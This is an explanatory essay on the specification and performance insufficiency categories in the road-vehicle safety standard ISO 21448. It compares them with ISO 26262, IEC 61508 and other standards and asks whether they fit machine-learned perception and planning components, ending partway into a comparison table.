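# Specification and performance insufficiencies in safety standards, and whether they fit learned components

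## Faults, specifications and learned components

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international safety standard for road vehicles, gives two possible causes of dangerous behaviour in a car when nothing has broken. A specification insufficiency is an inadequate description of what the car should do, and a performance insufficiency is a lack of capability in the equipment. The standard groups the two as functional insufficiencies and defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from them. It applies to functions that use sensors and complex software to perceive their surroundings, such as automatic emergency braking and automated driving. Part of that software now uses machine learning, so engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its behaviour as instructions. It is therefore unclear whether two categories built around written requirements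 can be used to classify its misbehaviour.

### Faults, errors and failures

The older vocabulary of safety engineering describes things that go wrong inside a system. In a car, for example, the brake control unit is a small computer that converts pressure on the pedal into braking force. Suppose one of its memory cells sticks at the wrong value. The stuck cell is the fault, and it causes the unit to record half the braking force the driver requested. This wrong internal state is the error, which nobody outside the unit can see yet. The failure occurs when the car brakes at half strength.

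Published definitions follow the same order. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving that draws on ISO's vocabulary, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. The companion entry, FAME's *Failure* (2025), defines a failure as the permanent or temporary end of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) traces the progression from three kinds of cause: random hardware issues, systematic hardware issues and systematic software issues. The stuck memory cell is random, affecting one car at an unpredictable time. A systematic fault enters during specification, design or manufacture, as when a programmer types the wrong conversion factor for pedal pressure. Every car in the series then has the mistake, and the weak braking returns whenever the same inputs do. The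 terms also depend on the level at which an engineer looks. A pedal sensor that stops sending a signal has failed as a sensor, but the missing signal is a fault in the braking system as a whole. A failure becomes a hazard only where the surroundings let it contribute to an accident, so half-strength braking on an empty test track is not a hazard.

### What ISO 26262 covers

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic safety systems. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from such malfunctions. The series adapts IEC 61508, a generic standard for these systems, to cars. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), is part of the second edition, which replaced the 2011 edition.

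Engineers who follow the standard begin with a hazard analysis. They rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how likely people are to be in a situation where the event could harm them, and how well those people could control the outcome. They use these ratings to assign one of four integrity levels, A to D, with D the most stringent. They set a safety goal for each event that receives a level, then derive a safety concept from that goal, followed by hardware and software requirements. ISO illustrates the process with an airbag. The hazard is that the airbag deploys at the wrong moment, and the goal is that it deploys only in a crash that requires it. The design can use two independent accelerometers with different orientations and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the airbag fires.

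These measures guard against departures from a function that has already been specified. Using two accelerometers protects against a fault in one of them, but engineers must still decide which crashes require an airbag. The same guidance states that it does not address "nominal performance", or how well a system without faults does its job. ISO 21448 states in its introduction that the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", meaning that a function working as intended does no unreasonable harm. The distinction between a fault and an unsafe specification is not always clear, since ISO's own guidance traces systematic faults to "design or specification issues", and safety standards differ over whether a wrong requirement is itself a fault.

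### Verification and validation

Each side of that premise has a corresponding check. Verification determines whether a system meets its specification, while validation determines whether the specification is right for the system's purpose.

Suppose an emergency braking system is required to stop the car before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane, in daylight and at speeds up to 50 km/h. Engineers can verify this by repeatedly driving at a dummy on a test track and checking that the car stops in time on every run. But pedestrians in traffic seldom stand still in the lane. They step out from behind parked vans, often at dusk. A car could pass every run and still hit people, and repeating the test would not reveal this. Only validation, which compares the function with the conditions of actual use, can show that the requirement omits most of the situations the system must handle.

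ISO 21448 ties validation to a level of risk. Its users set an acceptance criterion from traffic statistics, for instance one accident per so many kilometres. They then choose a validation target to support the claim that the car meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of so many hours without hazardous behaviour. Validation in this sense is assurance, from examination and tests, that the acceptance criteria "will be achieved with a sufficient level of confidence". This goes beyond comparing the car with a document, though it still depends on choosing the right criterion and driving in the right places.

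ISO explains that under IEC 61508, engineers build and test a single plant or a small number of systems, install them, and then validate them on site. Cars are mass-produced, so ISO 26262 places safety validation before release for volume production, and any problem that validation misses is present in the whole series.

### A working camera and a low sun

The premise of ISO 26262 does not cover the following case. A car with camera-based emergency braking drives west on a clear evening, and the low sun turns the middle of the camera image white. A pedestrian crosses within the white area, where there is no usable contrast. The software reports an empty road and the car does not brake, even though the camera performs within its data sheet, the cable delivers every frame, and the software processes each frame exactly as its programmers intended.

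A mechanic who searches this car for a fault will find none, because no memory cell is stuck and no factor is mistyped. Adding a second camera of the same type, pointing the same way, for redundancy would not help, because the low sun would blind both at the same moment. The danger came from the combination of the low sun and a weakness already in the design. ISO calls a condition like the low sun a triggering condition.

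There are at least two ways to describe the weakness. The specification may have omitted low sun, and so never required the car to slow down or hand back control when glare washes out the image. Or it may have required detection against the sun, but the sensor's brightness range was too narrow to achieve it. In this case an engineer can find out which by checking the requirements document.

According to ISO, a system that relies on sensing its environment can behave hazardously even when it is free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. ISO lists causes including an inability to perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness when sensor inputs or surroundings vary, and decisions by an algorithm that differ from what people expect. The optical properties of the windshield can also affect a camera behind it.

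*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, reports that a need emerged during the 2016 to 2018 revision of ISO 26262 to complement the standard's failure-oriented approach. Some equipment limitations could violate a safety goal even when nothing in the vehicle had failed. A separate working group took up the problem.

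Its first result was ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2019), which appeared in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a provisional kind of ISO document. It dealt mainly with emergency braking and with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). At those levels a human driver still watches the road. The document had one chapter on verification and another on validation. According to ISO's draft of the same title (2021), the verification chapter concerns hazardous scenarios that engineers already know about, and the validation chapter concerns those they do not. National standards bodies voted on the draft between 20 January and 14 April 2021.

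ISO 21448 itself followed in June 2022. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added a chapter on what manufacturers should do once customers are using the function. ISO's project to revise the standard, under the same title, dates from 14 October 2025. ISO 21448 is voluntary, like ISO 26262. ISO calls functional safety and SOTIF complementary, and a car needs both.

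### How engineers make a learned component

A learned component of a system gets its input-output behaviour from training on data. Delseny and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where instructions rather than data essentially determine the behaviour. They report that by 2021 emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping already depended heavily on camera perception that used machine learning. Planning, the choice of what the car should do next, had historically used other techniques, but they expected machine learning to become more common there too.

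ISO's wording moved in the same direction. The 2019 introduction mentions machine learning in passing, as something that a listed limitation "also includes". The corresponding sentence in the 2022 version begins "In particular". The 2022 table that assigns causes of hazards to standards also has a row, absent from the 2021 draft, for functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence. The row assigns these insufficiencies to ISO 21448 but does not divide them between specification and performance.

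A pedestrian detector can serve to show how engineers make such a component. They first collect a dataset, say several hundred thousand images from cameras on cars. People then go through the images and attach labels, here a box around every pedestrian. The detector is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and at the start its output is close to random. The engineers choose a training objective, a formula that scores how far the output is from the labels. With images x₁ to xₙ, labels u₁ to uₙ and a detector h whose parameters are θ, a typical objective is the average loss

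(1/n) × [L(h(x₁; θ), u₁) + … + L(h(xₙ; θ), uₙ)],

where L is small when output and label agree and large when they do not. Training is the search for values of θ that make this average small. A computer adjusts the parameters a little, checks whether the average has fallen, and carries on through many rounds. What remains at the end is the trained model: the function h with its parameters fixed. No line in it defines a pedestrian.

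This is supervised learning, the only kind that Delseny and colleagues consider. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of labels. The system acts, receives a reward, and changes to collect more reward over time. The reward serves as the training objective.

Finally, the engineers measure the model on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. A good score is evidence that the detector has not just memorised its examples. But the test set usually comes from the same cameras, roads and labelling rules as the training data, so it has the same gaps. The score is also an average. If 10,000 test images each contain one pedestrian and 100 of them show a low sun, a detector that misses the pedestrians in those 100 but finds all the others scores 99 per cent.

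Machine-learning theory uses the word "error" for the ways a model falls short, a sense unrelated to the brake unit's wrong internal state. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors by their causes: no function of the chosen type matches the target exactly, the training data are only a sample, and the search stops short of the best parameters. Each error is part of the distance between the model and a target function, which the scheme takes as given. A model could have none of these errors and still be dangerous if the labels and the loss define a different target from the one the designers intended.

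That possibility is the reason for the term proxy objective, which means a training objective or metric that stands in for what the designers want and can diverge from it. The same thing happens without computers. The manager of a telephone helpline wants callers' problems solved. Solved problems are hard to count, so she rewards staff for short calls, reasonably assuming that a competent adviser gets to the answer quickly. For a while, shorter calls do go with solved problems. Then the staff discover that the quickest way to shorten a call is to transfer it or hang up, and the figures improve as the service gets worse. The staff are doing the task the manager set, but it was the wrong task, and she can't tell that from the figures she watches.

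The average loss of the pedestrian detector is this kind of proxy. The designers want a car that does not hit people, but the loss measures how far the detector's output differs from the labelled boxes. Unless someone changes the weights in the loss formula, missing a pedestrian far off on the pavement raises the loss as much as missing one directly ahead.

Suppose the camera in the low-sun case feeds a detector of this kind. Nobody disputes the written requirement, "detect pedestrians". The dataset contained few images taken against the sun, and the loss function gave them no extra weight, though a larger network or a better sensor might have coped anyway. One engineer could call the dataset an incomplete specification, since it was the only place where anyone spelled out what "pedestrian" covers, while another could call the detector a weak implementation of a clear requirement. Reading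 the requirements document no longer settles the matter, because the engineers disagree about which document, if any, contains the specification. Delseny and colleagues count "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning. When a learned component behaves dangerously and nothing has broken, it remains an open question whether it was badly specified or not good enough, and whether that question has an answer.

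## The two categories in ISO 21448

ISO (2022) defines specification insufficiency and performance insufficiency, the two kinds of functional insufficiency, in largely the same words. Each definition describes an inadequacy, links it to dangerous behaviour, and requires a triggering condition to activate it, but the two differ in what is inadequate.

### The wording of the definitions

A specification insufficiency is an inadequate "specification, possibly incomplete". ISO's first example is an incomplete specification of the distance that adaptive cruise control should keep, which leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. The word "possibly" means the category also includes specifications that are complete but dangerous, such as a requirement to follow the car ahead at half a second. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the category as "incomplete requirements",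 which would exclude this case.

ISO also counts derived requirements as part of the specification. Engineers derive these from the main document, from assumptions about neighbouring components and from hazard analyses. Many companies keep them in a database and do not call them "the specification", but an inadequate one is still a specification insufficiency.

A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability". ISO's examples are limits on computing performance, sensor range and actuation, such as how hard the car can brake. The definition does not mention a requirement. A radar that detects objects up to 80 metres away has a limited range whether its engineers specified 80 metres or 100, so a component can fully meet its data sheet and still have a performance insufficiency. Specification and performance insufficiencies can therefore overlap.

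In both definitions, the effect can be either hazardous behaviour by the car or an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, indirect misuse. Misuse here means using the car in a way its manufacturer did not intend, short of sabotage. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a town misuses it directly, because this can itself cause the car to ignore a stop sign. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car misuses it indirectly, because this leaves nobody to correct a steering error but does not cause one. A driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect closed eyes can therefore have a functional insufficiency, even though it controls neither the steering nor the brakes.

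A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to one of these effects. Under ISO 21448, several conditions can build up gradually, and direct misuse can be a trigger. Scenarios can also include the state of the car, such as its tyre pressure. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a narrower definition that covers only conditions external to the car, which includes low sun but excludes low tyre pressure.

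Two of ISO's examples involve road signs, and ISO puts them in different categories. In one, the car cannot handle an uncommon sign because the specification omits it, which is a specification insufficiency. In the other, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO attributes this to a performance insufficiency, such as inaccurate perception or misclassification by the algorithm. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. An engineer sorting such cases has to know whether anyone specified how the system should treat the sign, which is harder to establish for a classifier that learned its signs from images.

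### Changes since the 2021 draft

In the introduction to its provisional 2019 document, ISO gave "performance limitations" as its only example of a danger not caused by a failure. ISO added insufficiencies of specification in the 2021 draft and renamed performance limitations "performance insufficiencies" in the 2022 standard.

Under the new name, an equipment limit counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to a hazard. Every sensor has a limited range, for example, but a range of 80 metres is harmless in a car that parks itself at walking pace. The change probably had little practical effect, since a note in the draft already stated that functional insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour "by definition".

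The causal wording changed more. The draft described a specification "leading to hazardous behaviour in combination with" triggering conditions, while the published definition describes one "contributing to" hazardous behaviour when triggering conditions activate it. The older phrase suggests a cause that is enough, given the condition, to produce the behaviour, whereas the newer one also allows for partial causes.

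Suppose a camera misses a cyclist at dusk, and the backup radar filters out slow objects. Either weakness alone would be harmless, because the other sensor would still detect the cyclist, but together they make the car dangerous. ISO calls these multiple-point functional insufficiencies. A single-point functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour on its own. Because the standard recognises partial causes, it may not be possible to attribute an accident to a single insufficiency.

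A note to the 2022 definition of functional insufficiency still uses the older verb, "lead to", although the note's next sentence uses "contribute". A reader who relied on "lead to" would set a higher threshold than the definitions do. The published definition of specification insufficiency also includes the clause on indirect misuse, which was not in the draft definition.

### From a triggering condition to harm

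ISO arranges these terms in a cause-and-effect model. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) illustrate the model with a car that automatically keeps its lane and its distance. The car uses a radar whose field of view is too narrow for curves. On a straight road, the radar detects the vehicle ahead and the function works as intended.

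On a curve, a slower vehicle ahead is the triggering condition. It activates the functional insufficiency, the radar's narrow view. The radar reports the vehicle late, and ISO calls this inadequate output of one element an output insufficiency. The car then brakes too late, which is hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle, and in the example it hits the vehicle ahead.

An output insufficiency does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. If another sensor reports the vehicle in time, the radar's late report has no effect on the car's behaviour. Hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if the surroundings allow it, as when there is a vehicle to hit, and nobody regains control in time. ISO treats both conditions as factors that contribute to harm but are not its source. When the insufficiency is at vehicle level, the model has no output stage. For example, a badly specified following distance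 directly causes the car to drive too close.

Both categories can occur within one drive. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can observe the loads of vehicles ahead only to a limited extent, so the car does not increase its distance from the truck. This omission is the hazardous behaviour, and it results from a performance insufficiency in sensing that the presence of the ice activates. When the ice falls, the planning software carries out an evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified badly, and the car swerves or endangers a vehicle in the next lane. This is a specification insufficiency in planning, triggered by the falling ice.

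The same researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center, found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both insufficiencies rely on it. ISO's diagrams show it as behaviour that results from functional insufficiencies and may result in a hazard, but defining it that way would be circular. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm instead. A hazard would be a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour would be behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

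In practice, developers have to decide when a behaviour counts as hazardous. ISO 21448 lets them do this by setting physical parameters as part of an acceptance criterion. Two manufacturers could choose different minimum following distances, and the same specification would then be insufficient for one and adequate for the other.

The model also allows engineers to convert an acceptable rate of harm into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues reproduce a formula for this from an annex to the standard:

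A = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

Here A is the acceptable rate of a given harm and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P₁ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, P₂ the probability that nobody then regains control, and P₃ the probability that the harm has the severity in question. Suppose, with invented figures, that A is one injury per 100 million hours and each probability is one in ten. The tolerable rate R is then one occurrence per 100,000 hours. The annex sets the test effort needed to support this rate with confidence α at −ln(1 − α)/R. At 95 per cent confidence this is about 300,000 hours, compared with 300 million if engineers had to test for the injury itself.

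Putze and colleagues object that several behaviours can lead to the same harm, as they do behind the truck, so engineers must add up their contributions. The probabilities also depend on how the car drives, since a car that takes motorways more often will follow more trucks. More important for the two categories, R is the same rate whatever caused the behaviour. A test fleet that recorded late braking once in 50,000 hours would show that the car had missed its target, but not whether a requirement or the radar was at fault.

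### The whole vehicle and its elements

A description such as "keep a safe distance on motorways" applies to the whole vehicle. The radar, the planning software and the brakes are elements that carry it out. The scope clause of ISO 21448 covers specification insufficiencies at both the vehicle and element levels, but performance insufficiencies only at the element level. A note to the definition of functional insufficiency, however, allows either category at either level.

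The corresponding note in the 2021 draft matched the scope clause, so ISO later widened the note but did not change the clause. The mismatch may persist in the second edition, since the abstract on the project's French-language page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, repeats the narrower scope. ISO began studying a working draft of that edition on 3 July 2026.

One argument for the narrower version is that ISO defines the intended functionality as "specified functionality" at vehicle level. A specification can be wrong, but only the elements that implement it, such as sensors and brakes, can be too weak. If a car cannot stop in time on ice, an engineer who follows the scope clause must attribute this either to a weak element, such as the brakes, or to a vehicle-level specification that allowed too high a speed. Under the wider note, the engineer could also conclude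 that the car as a whole lacks the capability.

On the narrow reading, the only category available at vehicle level is a specification insufficiency. Anyone who sees only the whole car, such as a crash investigator without access to its components, therefore could not identify a performance insufficiency, because that requires tracing the behaviour to an element of the system.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which applies ISO 21448 to driving functions that use AI, follows the wider note. It expresses the vehicle's target performance as an upper bound on the probability of certain collisions, based on the acceptance criteria. A vehicle can miss this target because its equipment is weak or because its driving rules are bad, so the bound alone does not separate the two causes.

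Putze and colleagues also question whether intended functionality is the same as specified functionality. Society's demands, engineers' intentions and the written specification can all differ. ISO 21448 does have one criterion independent of the specification, because it defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable according to society's moral concepts. A specification can therefore be insufficient even if it states exactly what its developers intended.

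### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO also divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, which gives four areas. Conrad and Schildbach explain that the aim is to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The 2021 draft numbered the known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones Area 3. The other two areas contain the known and unknown scenarios in which the system behaves safely.

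According to ISO's notes, both specification and performance insufficiencies can be known or unknown at a given time. Unknown scenarios therefore do not belong only with bad specifications, even though nobody can write a requirement for a situation nobody has thought of. For example, a team may know that its specification omits low sun. It may also have required the detection of all pedestrians without knowing that its detector often misses people in wheelchairs.

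Until someone establishes that a gap or a limit can contribute to dangerous behaviour, ISO calls it a "potential" insufficiency. An engineer can identify the stuck memory cell in a brake controller as a fault without asking where the car is driving, whereas a sensor's range or a line in a specification becomes an insufficiency only if it matters in some scenario. ISO nevertheless accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults.

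### A test for telling the categories apart

The definitions suggest a way to choose between the two categories, though this is an interpretation and not a rule in the standard. If the hazard would have remained even if the element had met its specification perfectly in this scene, the specification was insufficient. Otherwise, the element's performance was insufficient.

A car with automatic emergency braking approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The system takes half a second to react, during which the car travels 7 metres. On a dry road, the car then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in another 12 metres, for a total of 19 metres. On ice, it brakes at only 2 m/s² and needs 55 metres in total. The specification requires the detector to report a pedestrian at 40 metres in daylight, including against a low sun.

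| Scene | Actual detection distance | Stopping distance | Outcome | Outcome with detection at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, sun behind the car | 40 m | 19 m | Car stops | Car stops |
| Dry road, low sun ahead | 12 m | 19 m | Impact at 38 km/h | Car stops |
| Ice, sun behind the car | 40 m | 55 m | Impact at 28 km/h | Impact at 28 km/h |
| Ice, low sun ahead | 12 m | 55 m | Impact at 47 km/h | Impact at 28 km/h |

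On the dry road with a low sun, a detector that met its specification would have prevented the collision, so this is a performance insufficiency. On ice with the sun behind the car, the car hit the pedestrian even though the detector met its specification. This is a specification insufficiency, because the 40-metre requirement was ample on the dry road but inadequate on ice.

The test can miss a contributing insufficiency, as it does when ice and low sun occur together. The car would hit the pedestrian even with perfect detection, so the test classifies the case as a specification insufficiency. But the detector's shortfall also raised the impact speed from 28 to 47 km/h, and under the 2022 wording it is natural to count both insufficiencies as contributing. An engineer therefore also needs to ask whether the existing equipment would still have left a hazard if the specification had been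 adequate. In this scene it would have, because the detector detected the pedestrian only at 12 metres.

The reverse question is also difficult, because more than one specification could be adequate. For ice, the engineers could require detection at 55 metres, which the camera may be unable to achieve. They could instead limit the car to about 42 km/h, at which it can stop within 40 metres on ice. The camera looks too weak when compared with the first specification but is good enough for the second, and the definitions do not determine which comparison is right.

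Engineers can also change the category by editing the specification. If they exempt low sun from the 40-metre requirement, the collision on the dry road becomes a specification insufficiency, though nothing in the car has changed. Under ISO's note on intended behaviour, developers may take the inherent limits of their components into account when they decide what nominal behaviour is, so they could justify such an exemption.

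Excluding ice from the operational design domain, the conditions for which the function is designed, would have a similar effect on paper. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that limiting safety to defined conditions is inadequate. Something must keep the car out of the excluded conditions, and the car needs an acceptably safe response if an unforeseen event forces it into them. On that view, a specification that excludes ice but does not cover unexpected ice is still insufficient.

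### The categories applied to a trajectory planner

In one of the few published case studies using the standard, Conrad and Schildbach analysed a trajectory planner for German motorways, the software that computes the car's path and speed. Every 50 milliseconds, it predicts the car's motion over the next 6 seconds and chooses the steering and drive forces that minimise a cost function, subject to constraints such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. The planner is an optimisation program with written requirements, not a trained model, so the test should be relatively easy to apply. They also assumed that the planner receives accurate information about its surroundings, which excludes sensor weaknesses.

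To find insufficiencies, Conrad and Schildbach used methods that ISO 21448 lists, including analysis of the operational design domain, of the algorithm and of extreme parameter values. *Risk Management Core* (2023) reports that the standard gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for specification insufficiencies. That seems too strong, since the lists that Conrad and Schildbach reproduce include an analysis of requirements and, for planners, "known insufficiencies of the specification of machine learning". But they found that the standard describes its techniques only in very general terms, and had to interpret them for their own case.

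The study lists 14 numbered functional insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions, some with several variants. Many are still unconfirmed, because confirming them would require simulations or road tests. The table of results pairs conditions with insufficiencies and, in most cases, with a proposed response. It does not label any insufficiency as one of specification or of performance. This is only one study, but it suggests that engineers can do much of the work the standard requires without choosing between the categories.

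The counterfactual test can supply some of the missing labels. In congestion, the planner cannot help form a rescue alley, the gap that drivers leave for police and ambulances. Its initial requirements don't provide for one, so perfect compliance would leave the ambulance stuck, and the specification is insufficient. The specification is also insufficient for vehicles close behind the car. It explicitly excludes them from collision avoidance on the grounds that the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. As a result, sudden braking can cause a collision. The designers considered the vehicle behind and chose to ignore it, so this requirement is insufficient but not incomplete.

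The planning horizon is a third specification insufficiency, and here Conrad and Schildbach provide the arithmetic. A car that must be able to stop within the planner's horizon can drive no faster than

v = T × a,

where T is the horizon and a is the deceleration available in the worst case. With the specified 6 seconds, a car at 130 km/h must be able to brake at about 6 m/s². But the initial operational design domain includes roads with a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, on which a car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s². The formula then gives a maximum of roughly 32 km/h. A planner that looks exactly 6 seconds ahead, as specified, could still find a stationary queue too late.

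A slow computation is a performance insufficiency. The planner must deliver a trajectory within 30 milliseconds, and a wild boar that runs onto the road may make the optimisation too hard to finish in time. If the planner had met the deadline with a safe trajectory, there would have been no hazard. But Conrad and Schildbach note that it is generally impossible to guarantee that the computation finishes in time, so a critic could instead blame the designers for relying on the deadline.

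The planner's tyre model is harder to classify. The planner predicts the car's motion with a simplified, linear model of the tyres, which can be badly wrong when the road suddenly becomes slippery. It may then plan a path that the car cannot follow. One requirement is that every trajectory be drivable even at the lowest friction consistent with the road data. A planner that met this requirement would have avoided the hazard, which points to a performance insufficiency. But the design also prescribes the linear tyre model, so software that follows the design exactly would still have the hazard, which points to a specification insufficiency. Since ISO counts derived requirements as part of the specification, an engineer can apply the test to either the drivability requirement or the design, and the two give different answers.

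## Where other safety standards put a wrong specification

Safety engineers called a mistake in a requirement a systematic fault before ISO 21448 existed. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted the same way, but keeps them separate because, it says, they need different measures. If they do not, a specification insufficiency is the same thing as an ordinary requirements error.

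### ISO's reason for a separate category

According to ISO, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers only deviations from it. A functional insufficiency can cause harm without any deviation, so ISO concludes that such insufficiencies need other measures and a separate standard.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* finds an implicit assumption in ISO 26262 that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. This assumption reflects where ISO drew the boundary of that one standard. A standard without this assumption would have no reason to leave dangerous requirements out of its scope.

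The claim that nothing deviates is true when a car's top-level specification is itself dangerous. If the manufacturer specified a gap of half a second to the vehicle ahead, a car that keeps that gap meets its specification. The claim is weaker for lower-level requirements. Suppose the vehicle-level specification is safe and requires a two-second gap on curves as well as straight roads, but an engineer makes a geometry error when deriving the radar's field of view from it. The radar meets its own requirement, but the car follows too closely on curves and so deviates from its specified functionality. Most engineers would call this a requirements error, but under ISO 21448 it is also a specification insufficiency, because the standard includes derived requirements. The scope clause excludes "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series", but readers can't apply that exclusion here unless they already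 know whether ISO 26262 covers this error.

The measures differ less than the argument suggests. ISO's examples for ISO 21448 include technical reviews and simulation, which engineers also use to find programming mistakes. ISO also describes the safe state in ISO 26262 as the analogue of the minimal risk condition in ISO 21448, a state such as a stop at the roadside that reduces risk when the car cannot complete its trip. The measures differ mainly in the search for unknown scenarios. An engineer analysing faults can start from a list of parts and the ways each can fail, but nobody has a list of everything that can happen on a road. Engineers try to make up for this by running long road tests and monitoring incidents after sale.

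Faults require different measures from insufficiencies, which is a good practical reason for a second standard. However, this does not support ISO 21448's division between specification and performance insufficiencies, because both go through the same search for triggering conditions and the same validation.

### Design intent and the written requirement

ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". Under this definition, an item malfunctions when it departs from what its designers intended, which may differ from the written specification.

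Two manufacturers could both specify a following gap of 0.5 seconds, one because an engineer mistyped the agreed figure of 1.5 seconds and the other because its team chose 0.5 seconds deliberately. Their specifications would be identical, and so would the way their cars drive. But the first car deviates from its design intent, which makes the typing mistake a systematic fault under ISO 26262, while the second has a specification insufficiency under ISO 21448. An investigator could tell the two cases apart only from the minutes of a meeting. And since ISO 21448 equates intended functionality with specified functionality, someone who follows that definition could classify both cases as specification insufficiencies.

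Omissions are even harder to classify, because the definition of a malfunction does not settle how general the design intent should be. A team that never thought about ice had no specific intention about it, so on one view its car cannot deviate from design intent by sliding on ice. But the team did intend the car not to hit people, and a car that slides into a pedestrian deviates from that. Nearly every specification insufficiency is also a malfunction if design intent includes such general aims, but hardly any is if it includes only what the designers specifically decided.

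Some wrong requirements do not fit well under either standard. According to ISO, ISO 21448 is not intended for existing systems with well-established and well-trusted methods of verification and validation, such as airbags. Suppose an airbag's designers choose a crash threshold that turns out to be too high. The airbag works as they intended, so ISO 26262 does not address the mistake, and ISO 21448 leaves it to the established methods.

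### Standards that include the specification

IEC 61508, the generic standard that ISO 26262 is derived from, has no such border. Brazendale (1995), of the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator of workplace safety, described a draft of IEC 61508 in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*. His example of a systematic fault is an error in specification or design that makes a system fail "under some particular combination of inputs under some environmental condition". This closely resembles an insufficiency and its triggering condition, 27 years before ISO 21448 appeared. The published version of IEC 61508 also lists human error in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure.

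*Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) describes how engineers derive software safety requirements under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. They first analyse the hazards of the equipment and its control system in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and misuse. They then derive the necessary safety functions from the hazardous events they find, and the software requirements from those functions. The analysis therefore includes hazards that can arise without a fault, but if engineers miss a hazard, the requirements will not cover it.

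Although IEC 61508 allowed for wrong requirements, Ladkin and Sieker also found that its 2010 edition did not require anyone to check safety requirements for consistency, ambiguity or relative completeness, meaning completeness against an explicit list of criteria. They cite a chemical plant whose requirements described a high-temperature warning in three places. One passage called for a message to the operator whenever the system sent the signal HOT, another called for it when the temperature was also above 60 degrees, and the third made an exception for when no operator was on site. In another case, researchers translated the requirements of an aircraft's flight guidance system into a formal language and had to correct nearly all of them.

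IEC 61508 has no separate category for capability limits. Jahanian (2025) notes that IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, requires the safety requirements specification to include environmental requirements as well as functional ones. If a gas detector stops responding in steam, an engineer could blame a missing environmental requirement or the choice of detector, and the cause would be systematic in both cases.

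Delseny and colleagues report that industries define "fault" and "error" differently. They follow the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, for whom a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of a change in the system's state that may lead to failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) developed this vocabulary. Under its definitions, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A wrong requirement is therefore a development fault. Many capability limits are too, since the taxonomy has a class for deliberate but non-malicious faults that arise from trade-offs. A camera with a narrow brightness range, chosen by its designers to save money, would belong to this class. Avizienis and colleagues acknowledge that people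 may recognise a failure of the specification only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure at all.

ARP4754B, a guideline for civil aircraft development from the engineering body SAE International, uses "validation" to mean determining that requirements are correct and complete. A mistake in a requirement is a development error, like a mistake in design or implementation. Verification should reveal that a sensor is too weak to meet its requirement, and validation should reveal that the requirement itself was too low.

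ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, does not require manufacturers to classify a hazard as a specification or a performance insufficiency. They must identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions. A thermometer that reads low in a cold room can mislead a nurse whether its specification omitted cold rooms or its sensor was inaccurate in them. Either way, the manufacturer has to record a hazard in normal use and reduce the risk.

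UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, asks developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. A gap in the requirements or a sensor with too short a range weakens that argument, and developers must deal with both. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that developers consider the vehicle's overall risk as well as each separate hazard, and that the standard supplies long lists of unusual conditions to consider. But whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means in it, and defining it too narrowly is the same kind of mistake as writing a bad requirement.

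The table applies these schemes to the emergency braking car from the previous section, whose detector had to report pedestrians at 40 metres. The assignments are interpretations, and the medical standard applies only by analogy.

| Scheme | 40-metre requirement, too short on ice | Detector that misses 40 metres in low sun |
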